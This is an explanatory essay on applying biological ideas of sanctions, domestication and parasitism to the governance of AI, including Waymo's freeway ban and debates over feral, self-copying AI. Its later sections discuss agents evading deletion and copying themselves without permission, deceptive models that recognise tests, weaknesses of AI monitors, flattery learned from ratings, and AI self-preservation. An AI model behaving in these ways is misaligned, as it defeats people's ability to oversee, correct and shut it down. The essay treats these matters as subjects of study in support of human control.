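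Probation also works only if the system that passes the checks is the one that goes on prescribing. A new human doctor is still the same person after the first 100 patients, but a company could replace the model behind its service, and the physicians' earlier approvals would then be weak evidence about the new model. A careful regulator would restart the checks after any large change, or at least return to daily review for a while.

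### Taking Waymo off the freeway

Waymo operates driverless taxis in 15 American cities and began offering freeway trips in California in November 2025. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), filed with NHTSA, the US road-safety agency, describes six events in Phoenix on two days in April 2026, in which Waymo cars drove past ramp-closure signs and into construction zones. After similar incidents in May, Waymo paused freeway rides nationwide, changed its system and began gradually resuming the rides in late July.

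On November 5, 2026, three Waymo cars entered a closed construction zone on a freeway near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. In a separate incident, a car tried to get around highway patrol vehicles that were slowing traffic. On November 11, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from running or testing driverless cars on freeways. The department cited "recurring incursions" into construction zones despite the company's earlier corrections, according to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026).

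The ban covers only the part of the service where the fault appeared. Waymo's cars still drive on city streets, where they give more than half a million rides a week (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides in its other markets too, though it kept testing there with specialists behind the wheel. California will lift the ban once the company shows that its cars respond safely to roadworks, emergency vehicles and other hazards.

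A graded response like this keeps most of the benefit while the company fixes the fault, and gives the company a clear way to return to full service. A regulator that could only ban every Waymo car would probably have taken longer to act on incidents that injured nobody.

California held Waymo's cars to a fixed standard on a particular hazard instead of comparing them with human drivers. A pea plant does compare its partners, and keeps a mediocre nodule when the others are worse. If California did the same, Waymo's safety record would count strongly in its favour. The company found that, over more than 270 million driverless miles through June, its cars were in 82% fewer crashes causing injuries than comparable human drivers, and 95% fewer causing serious injuries.

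There is a case for doing so. An average over all roads can hide a serious fault on one kind of road, and a car that drives among construction workers endangers people who never chose to ride in it. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, also told Sataua that Waymo keeps changing its software and vehicles, so its record from earlier miles may not describe the cars now on the road. But if passengers who would have taken a Waymo on the freeway go with a more dangerous human driver instead, the ban makes them less safe, and a count of Waymo crashes won't show that harm.

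The ban also applies to cars that never entered a construction zone. This would be unfair to human drivers, and a state normally suspends only the licence of the person at fault. But Waymo's cars share a driving system, so a mistake by three of them is good evidence about the rest, and a correction can reach the whole fleet.

None of these cars was cheating in the biological sense, since nothing suggests that they or Waymo gained by missing a closure sign. The failure looks like a lack of ability. California did not need to determine whether the cause was cheating or inability, just as a pea plant can starve a nodule that supplies little nitrogen, whatever the reason.

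### Fines on companies

The European Union has broader powers over the models themselves. Since August 2, 2026, its AI Act has let the European Commission evaluate general-purpose models (those that can do many kinds of tasks), restrict their access to the EU market and fine their providers. According to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026), the maximum fine is 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

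The two limits are equal for a company with a turnover of €500 million. A start-up with a turnover of €50 million could face a fine of up to 30% of its turnover, while a company with €20 billion could pay at most €600 million. By the deterrence inequality, if the larger company expected a one-in-ten chance of the maximum fine and no risk of mistaken punishment, it would still gain from any breach worth more than €60 million. Losing access to the European market could cost it far more, so the power to withdraw access may deter large companies better than the fine does.

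Either way, the company bears the penalty, because a model owns no money and signs no contracts. A fine changes the model's behaviour only if the company responds by retraining, restricting or withdrawing it. Likewise, fining the owner of a dog that bites changes the dog's behaviour only if the owner trains it or keeps it on a lead.

Penalizing the company makes sense while companies control their models. The company decides what to release and can usually change it, so it is the party a penalty can influence. But a company can want to fix a fault and not know how. Waymo had strong reasons to keep its cars out of roadworks after the first pause, yet they drove into roadworks again. A larger fine might not have led to a better fix.

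### Models that nobody can recall

All these measures work only if somebody can still switch the model off. Some developers publish their models' weights. Anyone who downloads them can run the model on their own computers, alter it and pass it on, and the developer can't retrieve the copies. Removing the weights from the original website stops some new downloads but doesn't affect copies already running elsewhere.

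After a model has been released for download, regulators can still act against businesses that offer it to the public, and the largest models need expensive hardware, which limits who can run them. These limits restrict how people use the copies, but they can't ensure that no copies remain. If the model were later found to be dangerous, it would be too late to recall it. Users can also train a downloaded model further and remove restrictions that its developer built in.

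The best downloadable models are only months behind the best models whose weights companies keep private, as measured by benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models. If that gap holds and a government forces a company to withdraw its newest model, people will be able to download one with similar scores within a few months. Benchmarks may miss differences that matter in practice, so the real delay could be longer.

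The same feature protects users. If OpenAI had published GPT-4o's weights, people who wanted to keep the model could have done so, and a business that had adapted it would not have to rebuild its software by January. A downloadable model gives customers an outside option and weakens the developer's hold over them, because the developer cannot withdraw it from everybody.

### Detecting exploitation and responding to it

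In Open Forum's *The six-legged smart phone*, the philosopher Rachael Brown and the evolutionary biologist Rob Brooks argue that being able to stop using a smartphone is no longer enough to protect people from its harms. They define a parasite as a species that benefits from a close relationship with a host that bears a cost. In their view, phones began as mutualists that helped people find their way and keep in touch, but some popular apps now serve their makers and advertisers more than their users, taking time, attention and personal data.

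Brown and Brooks take from biology the idea that policing a partner requires the ability to detect exploitation and respond to it, usually by withdrawing what the partner wants. A reef fish can do both when a cleaner bites it, but phone users have difficulty doing either. Companies don't advertise the features they design to keep people scrolling, and a user who notices them may still need the phone to reach a bank or a government office.

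Brown and Brooks conclude that individual choice can't reliably restore the balance and that people need collective measures. They give Australia's ban on social media for children as an example, and call for limits on addictive features and on the sale of personal data.

A phone does not reproduce or gain anything for itself, so the parasite in this argument is the company behind the app. Calling the relationship parasitic also requires net harm to the user, which is hard to establish for a device with so many uses. In an interview with ANU Reporter, Brown emphasizes the benefits for people with disabilities or diabetes. In ANU's *Smartphones* (2025), she limits the description of users and phones as host and parasite to "at least some of the time".

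The point about policing does not depend on the parasite label, and it helps explain why some of today's controls on AI work better than others. Anyone on a California freeway can see a Waymo car enter a closed lane, and the state can ban the cars without leaving people stranded. ChatGPT's users noticed at once when GPT-4o disappeared, but participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments did not seem to notice how flattery was affecting them. Brown finds it hard to tell whether generative AI is making people less capable or freeing their minds for other work.

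Hu-Bolz and Stovold (2025), in *Can We Tell if ChatGPT is a Parasite?*, tried to make that question measurable. They describe a vicious circle in which a person asks a chatbot because it takes less effort than investigating the world directly. The person then gets worse at investigating, which makes the chatbot more attractive. Meanwhile, the chatbot learns about the person and the world from the questions.

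Hu-Bolz and Stovold simulated a user, a machine and the user's environment, each with two possible states. The user, for example, either has good knowledge of a task or doesn't. The current states determine the probabilities of each one's next state, and adjustable weights set how strongly one influences another. The user learns by trial and error which requests bring the best rewards. They then measured the flow of information with transfer entropy, which is how much one side's past helps to predict what the other does next.

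With one group of settings, the user strongly influenced the machine but learned almost nothing from it. The machine's behaviour became more predictable while the user's stayed varied. Hu-Bolz and Stovold call this parasitic.

The result follows largely from the settings, which gave the machine very little influence on the user: a weight of 0.1, compared with 6 in the runs where the two were closely linked. It is also possible for information to flow mostly one way without harm. A doctor may learn a great deal about a patient who learns little medicine in return, and the patient can still be better off. And a user whom the machine barely affects does not fit the description of the dependent person in the vicious circle.

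Hu-Bolz and Stovold acknowledge that they have not yet calibrated the model with real data, and they plan to study real users. To test for the vicious circle, they would have to measure how well people do the same tasks without a chatbot, before and after months of relying on one.

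## Could people go on sanctioning AI agents more capable than themselves?

People can retire a chatbot or bar a driverless car from the freeway because they control which AI systems run and which get copied. The yucca has this kind of control over its moth, even though it is the less capable partner. AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, may come to outdo people at planning, programming and persuasion. Researchers disagree about whether people could still control which agents get copied.

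Much of the argument depends on a distinction from farming between domesticated lineages, which reproduce under human control, and feral ones, which have escaped that control and reproduce on their own.

### The case for lasting control

Natural selection needs only variation, inheritance and differences in reproductive success. AI models meet these conditions because developers make many versions, keep some and base later versions on those. Some researchers infer that competition between AI companies will favour selfish models, since evolution in the wild usually favours organisms that put their own survival and reproduction first.

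The philosophers Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, reject that inference. Dog breeding meets the same conditions, yet it has produced many meek and obedient breeds, because people often kill aggressive dogs or stop them from breeding. They argue that the outcome depends on who controls reproduction. By that criterion, house cats are only partly domesticated, since most choose their own mates. But AI models are fully domesticated, since GPT-5, for example, did not arise from slightly altered copies that GPT-4 made of itself and that competed in the wild.

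Domesticated AI systems could still be dangerous. An army could select AI systems for killing, as some people breed dogs for fighting, and still control their reproduction. Boudry and Friederich claim only that the traits of AI systems will depend on what the people selecting them want, and that customers and regulators mostly want safe, obedient systems.

Commercial competition need not change this. Flying became much safer while airlines competed for passengers, because passengers cared about safety and governments regulated it. Boudry and Friederich concede that AI is harder to regulate. A nuclear reactor fails in a few well-understood ways, but a general-purpose AI system could do harm in many ways, and engineers understand little of what happens inside it.

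Drexler (2025), in *Why AI Systems Don’t Want Anything*, explains why the selection of AI models might not produce a survival instinct. Natural selection acts on whole organisms. Those that die young leave no descendants, so evolution has built self-preservation into nearly everything animals do. In AI development, selection acts on a model's parameters (its weights), designs and training procedures. Training repeatedly adjusts the parameters to reduce the model's errors on set tasks, and the model's survival doesn't count towards its score. Many AI products also combine several models that each run only briefly, which leaves no lasting individual for such an instinct to protect.

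In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry expects some AI systems to go feral eventually, either by accident or because somebody releases them on purpose. Boudry compares them to computer viruses, some of which rewrite their own code. Attackers and defenders have been adapting to each other for decades without a catastrophe. Boudry expects obedient AI systems to hunt down the feral ones, in which case people would not have to be as capable as the agents they sanction.

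### Breeders and ecosystems

In April 2026, the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels took a more worried view in *Evolvable AI*, published in the journal PNAS. The abstract, reprinted by The Living Library, distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria for selection and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in open environments and human control erodes.

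In Tierra, a digital ecosystem that researchers keep isolated from other computers, programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time, and nobody chooses the winners. Some evolved into parasites of other programs, and others into parasites of those parasites.

*Evolvable AI* argues that even a breeder scenario could go wrong, because AI developers breed for intelligence, and people control other species by being more intelligent than they are. Each gain in an AI's intelligence could therefore weaken the breeder's control. Breeding cows for more milk, by contrast, did not make them harder to control.

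Imperfect control can also make matters worse. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a news release from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, compares such control to antibiotics, which leave resistant bacteria alive to multiply.

An example with invented numbers shows how this could happen with software. Suppose a million AI agents are copying themselves without permission, and security software searches for them at regular intervals. Each search deletes 99.9% of ordinary agents but only half of a rare evasive kind. Between searches, each survivor copies itself until there are ten of it. The table shows the numbers after each round of deletion and copying.

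| Searches so far | Ordinary agents | Evasive agents |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 999,900 | 100 |
| 1 | 9,999 | 500 |
| 2 | 100 | 2,500 |
| 3 | 1 | 12,500 |
| 6 | 0 | 1,562,500 |

After two searches, the number of agents has fallen from a million to 2,600, and the software seems to be working. After six, there are more agents than at the start, and all of them are evasive. Because the survivors multiply tenfold after each search, the evasive agents decline only if a search deletes more than 90% of them. If the survivors could not copy themselves, six searches would leave only one or two agents. Selection for escape is therefore dangerous mainly when agents can reproduce without permission.

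In its release, the HUN-REN Centre calls for human control over AI reproduction to be central, absolute and complete. Pea plants have much less control over rhizobia and still get their nitrogen, even though poor strains persist in the soil. However, a strain needs a legume to get a place in a nodule, whereas a feral AI system could run on any suitable computer for as long as people kept it powered.

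### An objection to biological metaphors

In *Engineering and Responsibility*, the computer scientist Bryson dislikes applying biological metaphors to engineered systems. Engineers have a responsibility for their products that nobody has for the results of natural evolution. Talk of people and AI "co-evolving" can make a company's decision sound like a natural event. If a chatbot flatters its users, for example, somebody chose the ratings that trained it to flatter them.

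One reply is that selection can also act on engineered things. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026) explains that evolution does not require DNA, cells or life. If an AI system began making altered copies of itself, the copies that spread best would become more common, even though engineers had built the original.

The comparison with breeding also leaves people responsible. We can hold a breeder responsible for selling a dangerous dog and an owner for letting it roam. Bryson's objection is stronger against language that leaves out the breeder than against a prediction about what selection would do if the breeder lost control.

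### Judging agents by their behaviour

Boudry condensed his essay into a commentary, and PNAS published it in July 2026 with a reply from Müller, Steels and Szathmáry. In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), they argue that even human-controlled breeding can fail, because people will have to judge complex AI systems "phenotypically", by what they do rather than how they work inside. Such tests can easily miss rare disasters, as with Utah's checks on prescriptions.

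Running many copies of a model makes this worse. A model that fails disastrously in one task in 10 million would probably pass a trial of 100,000 tasks, but if its copies then carried out 100 million tasks a day, they would fail disastrously about ten times a day.

In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry accepts that people may have to judge AI by its behaviour, but points out that dog breeders did the same for thousands of years without knowing any genetics. But his paper with Friederich mentions that potato breeders sometimes accidentally produced poisonous varieties. Unlike a potato, an AI system might also recognize a test and behave differently during it.

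Boudry and Friederich agree that a selfish agent that understood how people were selecting it would hide its motives. But they object that this story assumes the selfishness it is meant to explain. They argue that for natural selection to produce a deceptive AI, selfishness would have to build up over many generations without developers noticing and selecting against it. Their argument does not rule out disasters from deceptive AI that arises in other ways.

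For anyone sanctioning AI agents, the chance of detecting deception matters more than its origin. Suppose a developer has 100 candidate models, 10 of which would deceive people after release. If its tests reject 80% of the deceptive models and 5% of the honest ones, about 2% of the models that pass are deceptive. If the models become better at hiding their behaviour and the tests reject only 20% of the deceptive ones, that share rises to almost 9%, close to the 10% expected from choosing at random.

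Boudry thinks current models are not deceptive in this sense. Language models learn from human writing, so they may produce scheming text in a story about a rogue AI and romantic text in a love story. When developers find such behaviour, they retrain the model, and newer models do better on tests of whether AI behaves as intended. But scores would also rise if models became better at recognizing tests, just as the squid's entrance conditions favoured *binK* mutants because they could get past its defences.

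Boudry also argues that a deployed model has no stake in deceiving anybody, because its future copies do not depend on whether the deception succeeds. That is doubtful for flattery, because training on people's ratings can reward it. Behaviour that misleads raters can then pass into later models, even if no model intends it. Drexler expects the main danger to come from systems that please people in ways that damage their judgement.

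People also have to judge new models quickly enough. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, estimates in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's researchers spent 11 weeks reviewing internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. They tentatively attributed 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI.

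The size of the speed-up is uncertain. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives METR's range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace. The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies, and much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers.

If the central estimate is right, AI progressed as much during the 11 weeks METR spent on its assessment as it would have in 22 weeks at the earlier pace. An evaluation that takes as long as it used to will therefore be further out of date when it appears. Unlike the slower partner in the Red King models, an inspector does not benefit from being slow. AI could also speed up the testing, but people would then be relying on AI to judge AI.

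### Keeping control of copying

*Evolvable AI* objects that Boudry and Friederich assume central control over copying. When developers publish a model's weights, thousands of people can alter and copy it, which looks more like an ecosystem than a farm. Boudry replies that selection by many people is still breeding. No central programme produced medieval crops or dog breeds, and because selectors want different things, AI systems are less likely to all evolve towards the same selfish type.

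This is a good reply to the claim that selfishness will become universal, but it does less to show that people could keep a dangerous model from spreading. If 20 developers each independently have a 95% chance of rejecting a dangerous variant, there is a 64% chance that at least one keeps it. Similarly, a symbiont that one host rejects can survive if another takes it in.

Some selectors may also want dangerous traits. Platforms might favour AI that keeps people hooked, and criminals might favour AI that evades filters or attacks computers. Boudry counts this as breeding by bad actors, not natural selection. He is right about the definition, but the humans controlling the AI would not be the people it threatened. Selecting agents to avoid detection also makes them harder for everyone else to sanction.

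The two sides also disagree about how close AI is to the ecosystem scenario. *Evolvable AI* describes the Darwin Gödel Machine, which keeps an archive of programs that write code. It picks one, has a language model rewrite it, and tests the new version. Successful versions can become parents of later ones. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry think this is edging towards the scenario. Boudry disagrees, because people chose the coding tests that determine which programs reproduce, and none of the programs copies itself in the wild.

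Other evidence on how near the danger is is mixed. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* reports that most systems that improve themselves without human help soon stop getting better. METR saw no clear bottleneck at Anthropic, but people there direct the research and supply the computers. Müller and colleagues cite reports of AI systems copying themselves, and METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment" without people knowing.

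Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, suggest replacing the argument over labels with measurements. They would have an assessor check an AI system for five properties:

- It can start new copies of itself.
- Its memories, instructions or code persist in later versions.
- Something varies them, such as retraining or self-modification.
- Some versions do better than others, for example by earning rewards or evading controls.
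- It has access to the outside world, such as web browsers or rented computers.

It is more useful for a regulator to ask whether a system can become a lineage than how intelligent it is. Rana and Singh would require developers of high-impact agents to record how each version descends from earlier ones, and would ban agents from acquiring computing power or deploying themselves without supervision. These rules would constrain developers who followed them, but not somebody who secretly altered a downloaded model.

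Domestication can also be reversed. *Getting Back to Nature*, a review of feral animals and plants, notes that domesticated species often do badly in the wild but that many have established themselves there. A reader of Boudry's essay pointed out that feral dogs still wag their tails, because they inherit traits that people bred into their ancestors. A feral AI system might likewise keep much of its obedience at first. That would be less reassuring after many generations of selection for avoiding deletion.

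Boudry and Friederich add that AI agents outside human control might not evolve blindly. If the agents understood their own design, they could plan improvements and choose which versions to keep. This would weaken the argument that natural selection must make them selfish, but people would have lost control of the agents' reproduction either way.

### Whether capability brings a drive to escape

Chess programs have become far better than any human player, and Boudry notes that they are no harder to control than before. He thinks a desire for self-preservation or dominance has to come from either deliberate programming or thousands of generations of blind selection.

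The chess example shows that a system can become very capable at a task without developing a drive to escape. It is weaker evidence about agents that act in the world outside the game, because a chess program has no representation of its own training or of the people who could switch it off. Boudry and Friederich themselves expect companies to build systems that represent both, because such systems would be more useful.

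Intelligence might lead to self-preservation without evolution. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell put it, "You can't fetch coffee if you're dead." Staying switched on helps with almost any goal, and so does having more money or computing power. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024) review this argument and describe it as showing that, under certain assumptions, advanced AI would probably seek power.

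Drexler disputes one of those assumptions, that the AI pursues lasting goals of its own. A system can answer questions about goals, or carry out a limited task, without having lasting goals of its own. Boudry makes a similar point by distinguishing two meanings of "goal". An animal's drive to survive persists across nearly everything it does, whereas a program's goal is a narrow target that somebody has set.

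The distinction is less clear for an agent that works for days on an assignment. Its owner set the goal, but the agent would still fail to reach it if somebody switched it off halfway. Drexler acknowledges that systems can show self-preserving behaviour because of how developers train or design them, because they imitate people, or because of economic pressure. He thinks developers can deal with these risks, since the risks depend on particular choices and do not follow from intelligence itself. This moves the disagreement from whether AI must want to escape to whether every developer will avoid building AI that wants to.

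Selection may also continue after training. *Deconfusing ‘AI’ and ‘evolution’* argues that code will become more common if its effects lead people or machines to maintain it, whatever its developers trained it to do. Suppose two agents do equally good work, but one organizes a company's files in a way that makes the agent harder to replace. The company will probably keep that agent longer, even though nobody chose it for that reason. Drexler's account of training does not rule out this kind of selection. Its strength would depend on how often companies replace their agents and whether such habits carry over into the next version.

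An AI system might also do harm without a drive to escape or high intelligence. The rabies virus can't plan, but it changes the behaviour of the mammals it infects, as the HUN-REN Centre points out in its release. *Robot Evolution* argues that evolving robots with only an animal's intelligence could be dangerous if they were numerous and cooperated. In *Instrumental succession*, people lose control of AI without any rebellion, because they start a process of growth and gradually let the AI manage more of it.

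Boudry accepts that a virus can cause havoc without wanting anything. AI without a drive would have one less reason to resist sanctions, but people would still have to prevent copying and notice when they were giving up decisions.

### AI systems that check other AI systems

Boudry's reassurance depends heavily on obedient AI. He argues that parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction and that predators rarely kill off all their prey. He grants that early humans were an exception and hunted several species of large animals to extinction. But those animals had no clever allies, whereas humans would have domesticated AI systems to help them against feral ones.

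According to Drexler, people who dismiss this defence assume that all highly capable AI systems are goal-seeking entities that will inevitably join together and rebel. He proposes dividing the work so that some models draw up plans, others evaluate them, and people decide. Other systems would then carry out tasks with limited authority and resources, and others would assess the results. A planning model could be far more intelligent than the person choosing between its plans, because it could not carry them out itself.

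Such a division limits what one faulty system can do, but the people deciding still have to trust the evaluations they receive. METR (2026) tested this kind of checking by having one model review another's actions and flag signs that it was secretly pursuing a second task. The monitor's performance depended on its strength relative to the agent's. This is a problem for a developer's most capable new model, since any older and better-understood monitor will probably be weaker.

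If the developer used a second copy of the new model as the monitor, it would share the first copy's faults. Three monitors that each miss a tenth of serious violations will all miss only one in 1,000 if their errors are independent, but one in ten if they are identical copies that make the same mistakes. Monitors from different developers would probably miss the same violations less often than copies would, though models trained on similar text may share weaknesses.

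People can check a monitor without following every step of its reasoning, by planting violations and counting how many it reports. This measures how well the monitor catches the kinds of violation that people thought to plant, but a more capable agent might find a kind that nobody had imagined.

Somebody also has to check the companies. METR (2026) read an unredacted version of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 and found that it mostly represented the evidence clearly. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but said those models might already have crossed an early-warning threshold.

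METR was able to publish that disagreement, which is some evidence of its independence. But it depended on Anthropic for access, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative for estimating the company's pace, saying the details could speed up other developers. Outside readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement, much as they would otherwise have to trust the company's. An inspector with a legal right to the evidence would at least not need the company's permission to see it.

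### Acting before anyone knows

*Evolvable AI* asked whether AI was approaching "a kind of Wuhan moment". Boudry objected that the virus behind COVID-19 came from a lineage that had evolved in wild animals for a very long time, whereas AI has always been domesticated. Müller and colleagues replied that he had misread the comparison. They meant that scientists had known every conceivable route by which such diseases reach people, and that stricter regulation could have constrained those routes.

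Boudry doubts that anybody could have listed all those routes before 2020 and thinks it will be just as hard to predict which feral AI systems will cause trouble. That is probably true, but a regulator may not need to predict this. All feral AI systems have to copy themselves without permission, so a rule against unauthorized copying covers even kinds that nobody has foreseen, much as a pea plant's sanctions cover new strains of bacteria.

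The reply also invokes the precautionary principle, under which a lack of full scientific certainty should not delay cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible harm. Müller and colleagues go further and want governments to plan for the worst outcomes experts consider possible. Boudry answers that caution can also do harm, arguing that opposition to nuclear power led to many deaths from fossil-fuel air pollution. He is more open to a narrower principle for catastrophic and irreversible risks, which even Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar critical of the precautionary principle, allows.

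How much people would lose through caution depends on the measure. A ban on releasing self-replicating agents would take away few of the benefits people now get from AI, and both Boudry and *Evolvable AI* support one. Absolute central control over all AI reproduction would take away much more. It would presumably end the publication of model weights and the outside option this gives customers, and it would give very few people the power to decide which AI systems exist.

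## Could people become the dependent partner?

People might keep the ability to switch off every AI agent but become too dependent on the agents to use it. A pea plant with too few good nodules has to go on feeding its mediocre ones. Similarly, a country that could no longer run its hospitals or power grid without AI agents would have to tolerate serious faults in them. Control therefore depends partly on how much each side would lose if the relationship ended.

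### What people would have to offer

Hendrycks (2023) argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that people will have little to bargain with. Reciprocity, in which one side helps because it expects help in return, lasts only while the help it gets back is worth having. People often cooperate with other people but rarely with ravens, which can do little for them. AI agents far more capable than people might likewise cooperate with one another and leave people out.

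Hendrycks doesn't expect other evolutionary sources of altruism to help either. Animals evolve to help relatives because relatives share their genes, but people are more closely related to cows than to AI. Groups of cooperators can outcompete other groups, but a group of people and AI agents would outcompete a group of agents alone only if the people added something.

Human help could lose its value to an agent as the agent becomes more capable. Suppose, with invented numbers, that helping a person takes an agent 1 unit of computing time, and that the person's help in return saves it 5. The agent gains on average if the person returns the favour more than one time in five. If the agent later becomes able to do the task the person did for it in half a unit, the person's help saves it at most half a unit, so the agent loses by helping even if the person always returns the favour.

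In Ricardo's example of wine and cloth, Portugal was better at making both but still gained from trading with England, because it had a limited number of workers. AI agents may not be limited in this way, because people can copy them. Suppose an agent does in one hour what takes a person 100 hours. If anyone can run another agent for $1 an hour, no employer who cares only about cost will pay the person more than $1 for those 100 hours. If computers are so scarce that an hour of the agent's time costs $1,000, the person's work is worth up to $10 an hour. People's bargaining power may therefore depend on the supply of computers and electricity as well as on how capable AI becomes.

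Boudry and Drexler doubt that training will produce agents with interests of their own. If they are right, the agents themselves will have no reason to abandon people. But an employer who compares costs could still replace people with perfectly obedient agents.

### Making AI agents depend on people

Hendrycks proposes several safeguards and expects each to be imperfect. Developers could train AI to weigh several moral views, as a parliament weighs its members' views. They could add an artificial conscience, a separate module that blocks harmful actions, and build tools to inspect what happens inside a model. Governments could regulate AI as strictly as aviation.

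Hendrycks also suggests that people help form a coalition of AI systems to restrain any system that tried to dominate the rest. Human groups have often banded together against would-be despots in this way. The coalition would fail if one system became stronger than all the others combined. It might also turn against people if it didn't need them, so he wants it to remain dependent on them.

He points to corals as evidence that very unequal partners can depend on each other. Most reef-building corals house algae that make food from sunlight. The coral gives the algae shelter and the compounds they need for photosynthesis. The algae produce oxygen, help remove waste and give the coral as much as 90% of the organic material they make.

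The coral has something the algae need, but it is less clear what people could supply to advanced AI. Hendrycks suggests programming AI so that it can't work properly unless people are doing well, or making its spread depend heavily on people in some other way. He calls this an artificial imposition. If agents could work more efficiently without people, selection would favour any that escaped the requirement.

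Suppose agents that need human approval to copy themselves double in number every month, while a rare kind that no longer needs approval quadruples. If the rare kind starts at one in a million, it catches up in 20 months.

An imposed dependence can still last if escaping it is hard enough. Mitochondria have not escaped in more than a billion years, because they would have to regain hundreds of lost functions. A requirement would be much weaker if a single change to an agent's code could remove it. Developers could make escape harder by building the requirement into many parts of the system, so that removing it from one part brought no advantage. Hendrycks expects such constraints to help mainly in the short term.

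He ends by recommending that people support safety research, avoid giving AI rights for the next several decades, and get companies and countries to cooperate so that competition doesn't force them to hand over control. He also advises against building AI that can suffer. Withholding rights keeps people free to decide which systems survive, but granting them could give AI a reason to cooperate if people lose control. An AI agent that valued owning property or making contracts would have a reason to preserve the human institutions that granted those rights.

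### Merging into one individual

In 2025, the evolutionary biologists Paul Rainey and Michael Hochberg suggested that people and AI might eventually become parts of a single evolutionary individual. Their main precedent is the eukaryotic cell, which arose from two microbes. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025) lists the early signs they see. AI already influences people's choice of partners, their careers and their access to education. People train AI, which shapes how they behave, and they increasingly rely on it for memory and decisions.

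In one possible future, people would provide reproduction and energy while AI served as the centre for information. The AI might be spread across many institutions and would not need to copy itself. In *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?*, Bownds (2025) summarizes the idea as a shift from competition between cultures to competition between combinations of culture and AI.

Dependence and influence are not enough to create a new individual. People also depend on electricity, and writing has changed how they think. The combination of people and AI would have to vary, reproduce and pass on its traits. Selection can't act at a higher level until entities of that kind exist, as Rainey (2023) explains in an essay for *Max Planck Research*.

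*Autogenic transitions in individuality* (Rainey, 2026) examines how this might happen when one partner comes from within the other's lineage, as AI comes from people. Transmissible cancers show that a new lineage can start this way. In dogs, Tasmanian devils and some shellfish, tumour cells have spread from animal to animal and evolved over many generations. These tumours still harm their hosts, but Rainey notes that a lineage can also become part of its host's reproduction. In experiments with microbes, mutant cells that exploited simple groups came to start new groups, much as eggs and sperm start new bodies.

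### Rainey's three routes

Rainey's first route involves AI that persists and changes without reproducing independently. Today's large language models broadly fit this description, because companies retrain them and carry improvements into later versions. Such systems can affect which people have more children, but a person and an AI system do not produce offspring together. The two would come closer to being one individual if institutions allowed people to have children only when paired with a particular AI system, though even then only the people would reproduce.

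The second route requires AI lineages that copy themselves with variations and form mutually beneficial partnerships with people. Rainey expects this route to need policing, sanctions or partner choice, because the interests of independent AI lineages could diverge from people's. This route has not begun on any scale, since people still control the copying of most AI models.

On the third route, children inherit AI from their parents. This requires a stable rule that gives each child a system derived from the ones the parents used, but the AI doesn't have to become part of human DNA. Rainey (2023), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, argues that the AI's side of reproduction would only require copying algorithms from the parents' devices to the child's. He finds elements of this in families that pass on phones, subscriptions and settings, and in 2026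 he called this route the clearest candidate for a new individual that starts from within a lineage.

Rainey mentions sanctions only for the second route. Inheritance from parents would tie an AI system's spread to the family's success, which should reduce conflict. Some conflict might remain, since *Wolbachia* also passes from parent to offspring and still manipulates its hosts.

Selection on families would also be very slow. Suppose a fifth of families have an AI assistant that leads them to have 10% more children, and every child inherits the same kind. The assistant would take about 15 generations, or 450 years, to reach half of all families, but companies now sometimes retire models after little more than a year. Most children also use whatever AI is on the market when they grow up, so their systems need not resemble their parents'.

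Businesses could evolve much faster. They already vary and compete, but Rainey points out that they don't ordinarily reproduce in the evolutionary sense. AI could change this by storing a company's routines, knowledge and ways of making decisions in software that someone could copy to a new site, where it would recruit staff. If such businesses produced copies every month, a variant with the same 10% advantage would grow from a fifth of them to half in 15 months.

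Competition would then favour the combinations of business and AI that copied themselves most reliably. Rainey thinks the people in them would probably be trained to follow the AI's routines, or hired or kept on for doing so. Franchises already copy a way of working from one site to another, but people at head office decide what to copy and where. For the scenario to happen, those people would have to hand over these decisions or lose control of them.

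### People as mitochondria

In every known transition of this kind, the parts lost much of their autonomy. The bacterium that became the mitochondrion was essential to its host's energy supply but came under the control of the nucleus. Rainey warns that people could likewise become essential but subordinate, even though they created AI. Once selection acted on the combination of people and AI, control could go to whichever part was best placed to coordinate reproduction, development and the flow of information.

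Hochberg is more hopeful. He told the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology that such a change would not necessarily be threatening, because many earlier transitions led to more complex and stable forms of organization despite a loss of autonomy. But a stable whole can be bad for its parts, and people, presumably unlike bacteria, care about running their own lives. The Santa Fe Institute's *Could humans and AI become a new kind of evolutionary individual?* (2025) reports that Rainey and Hochberg themselves want people to steer the process to keep their agency.

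The comparison with mitochondria does not fit the present, because people can still live without AI and control their own reproduction. A dating app may influence whom someone meets, but the couple still decide whether to have children.

In Rainey and Hochberg's scenario, people would still do the reproducing, but that would not guarantee them control. Cattle on a farm do the reproducing, but the farmer decides which of them breed. People would be in a similar position only if AI systems determined who had children, or how many.

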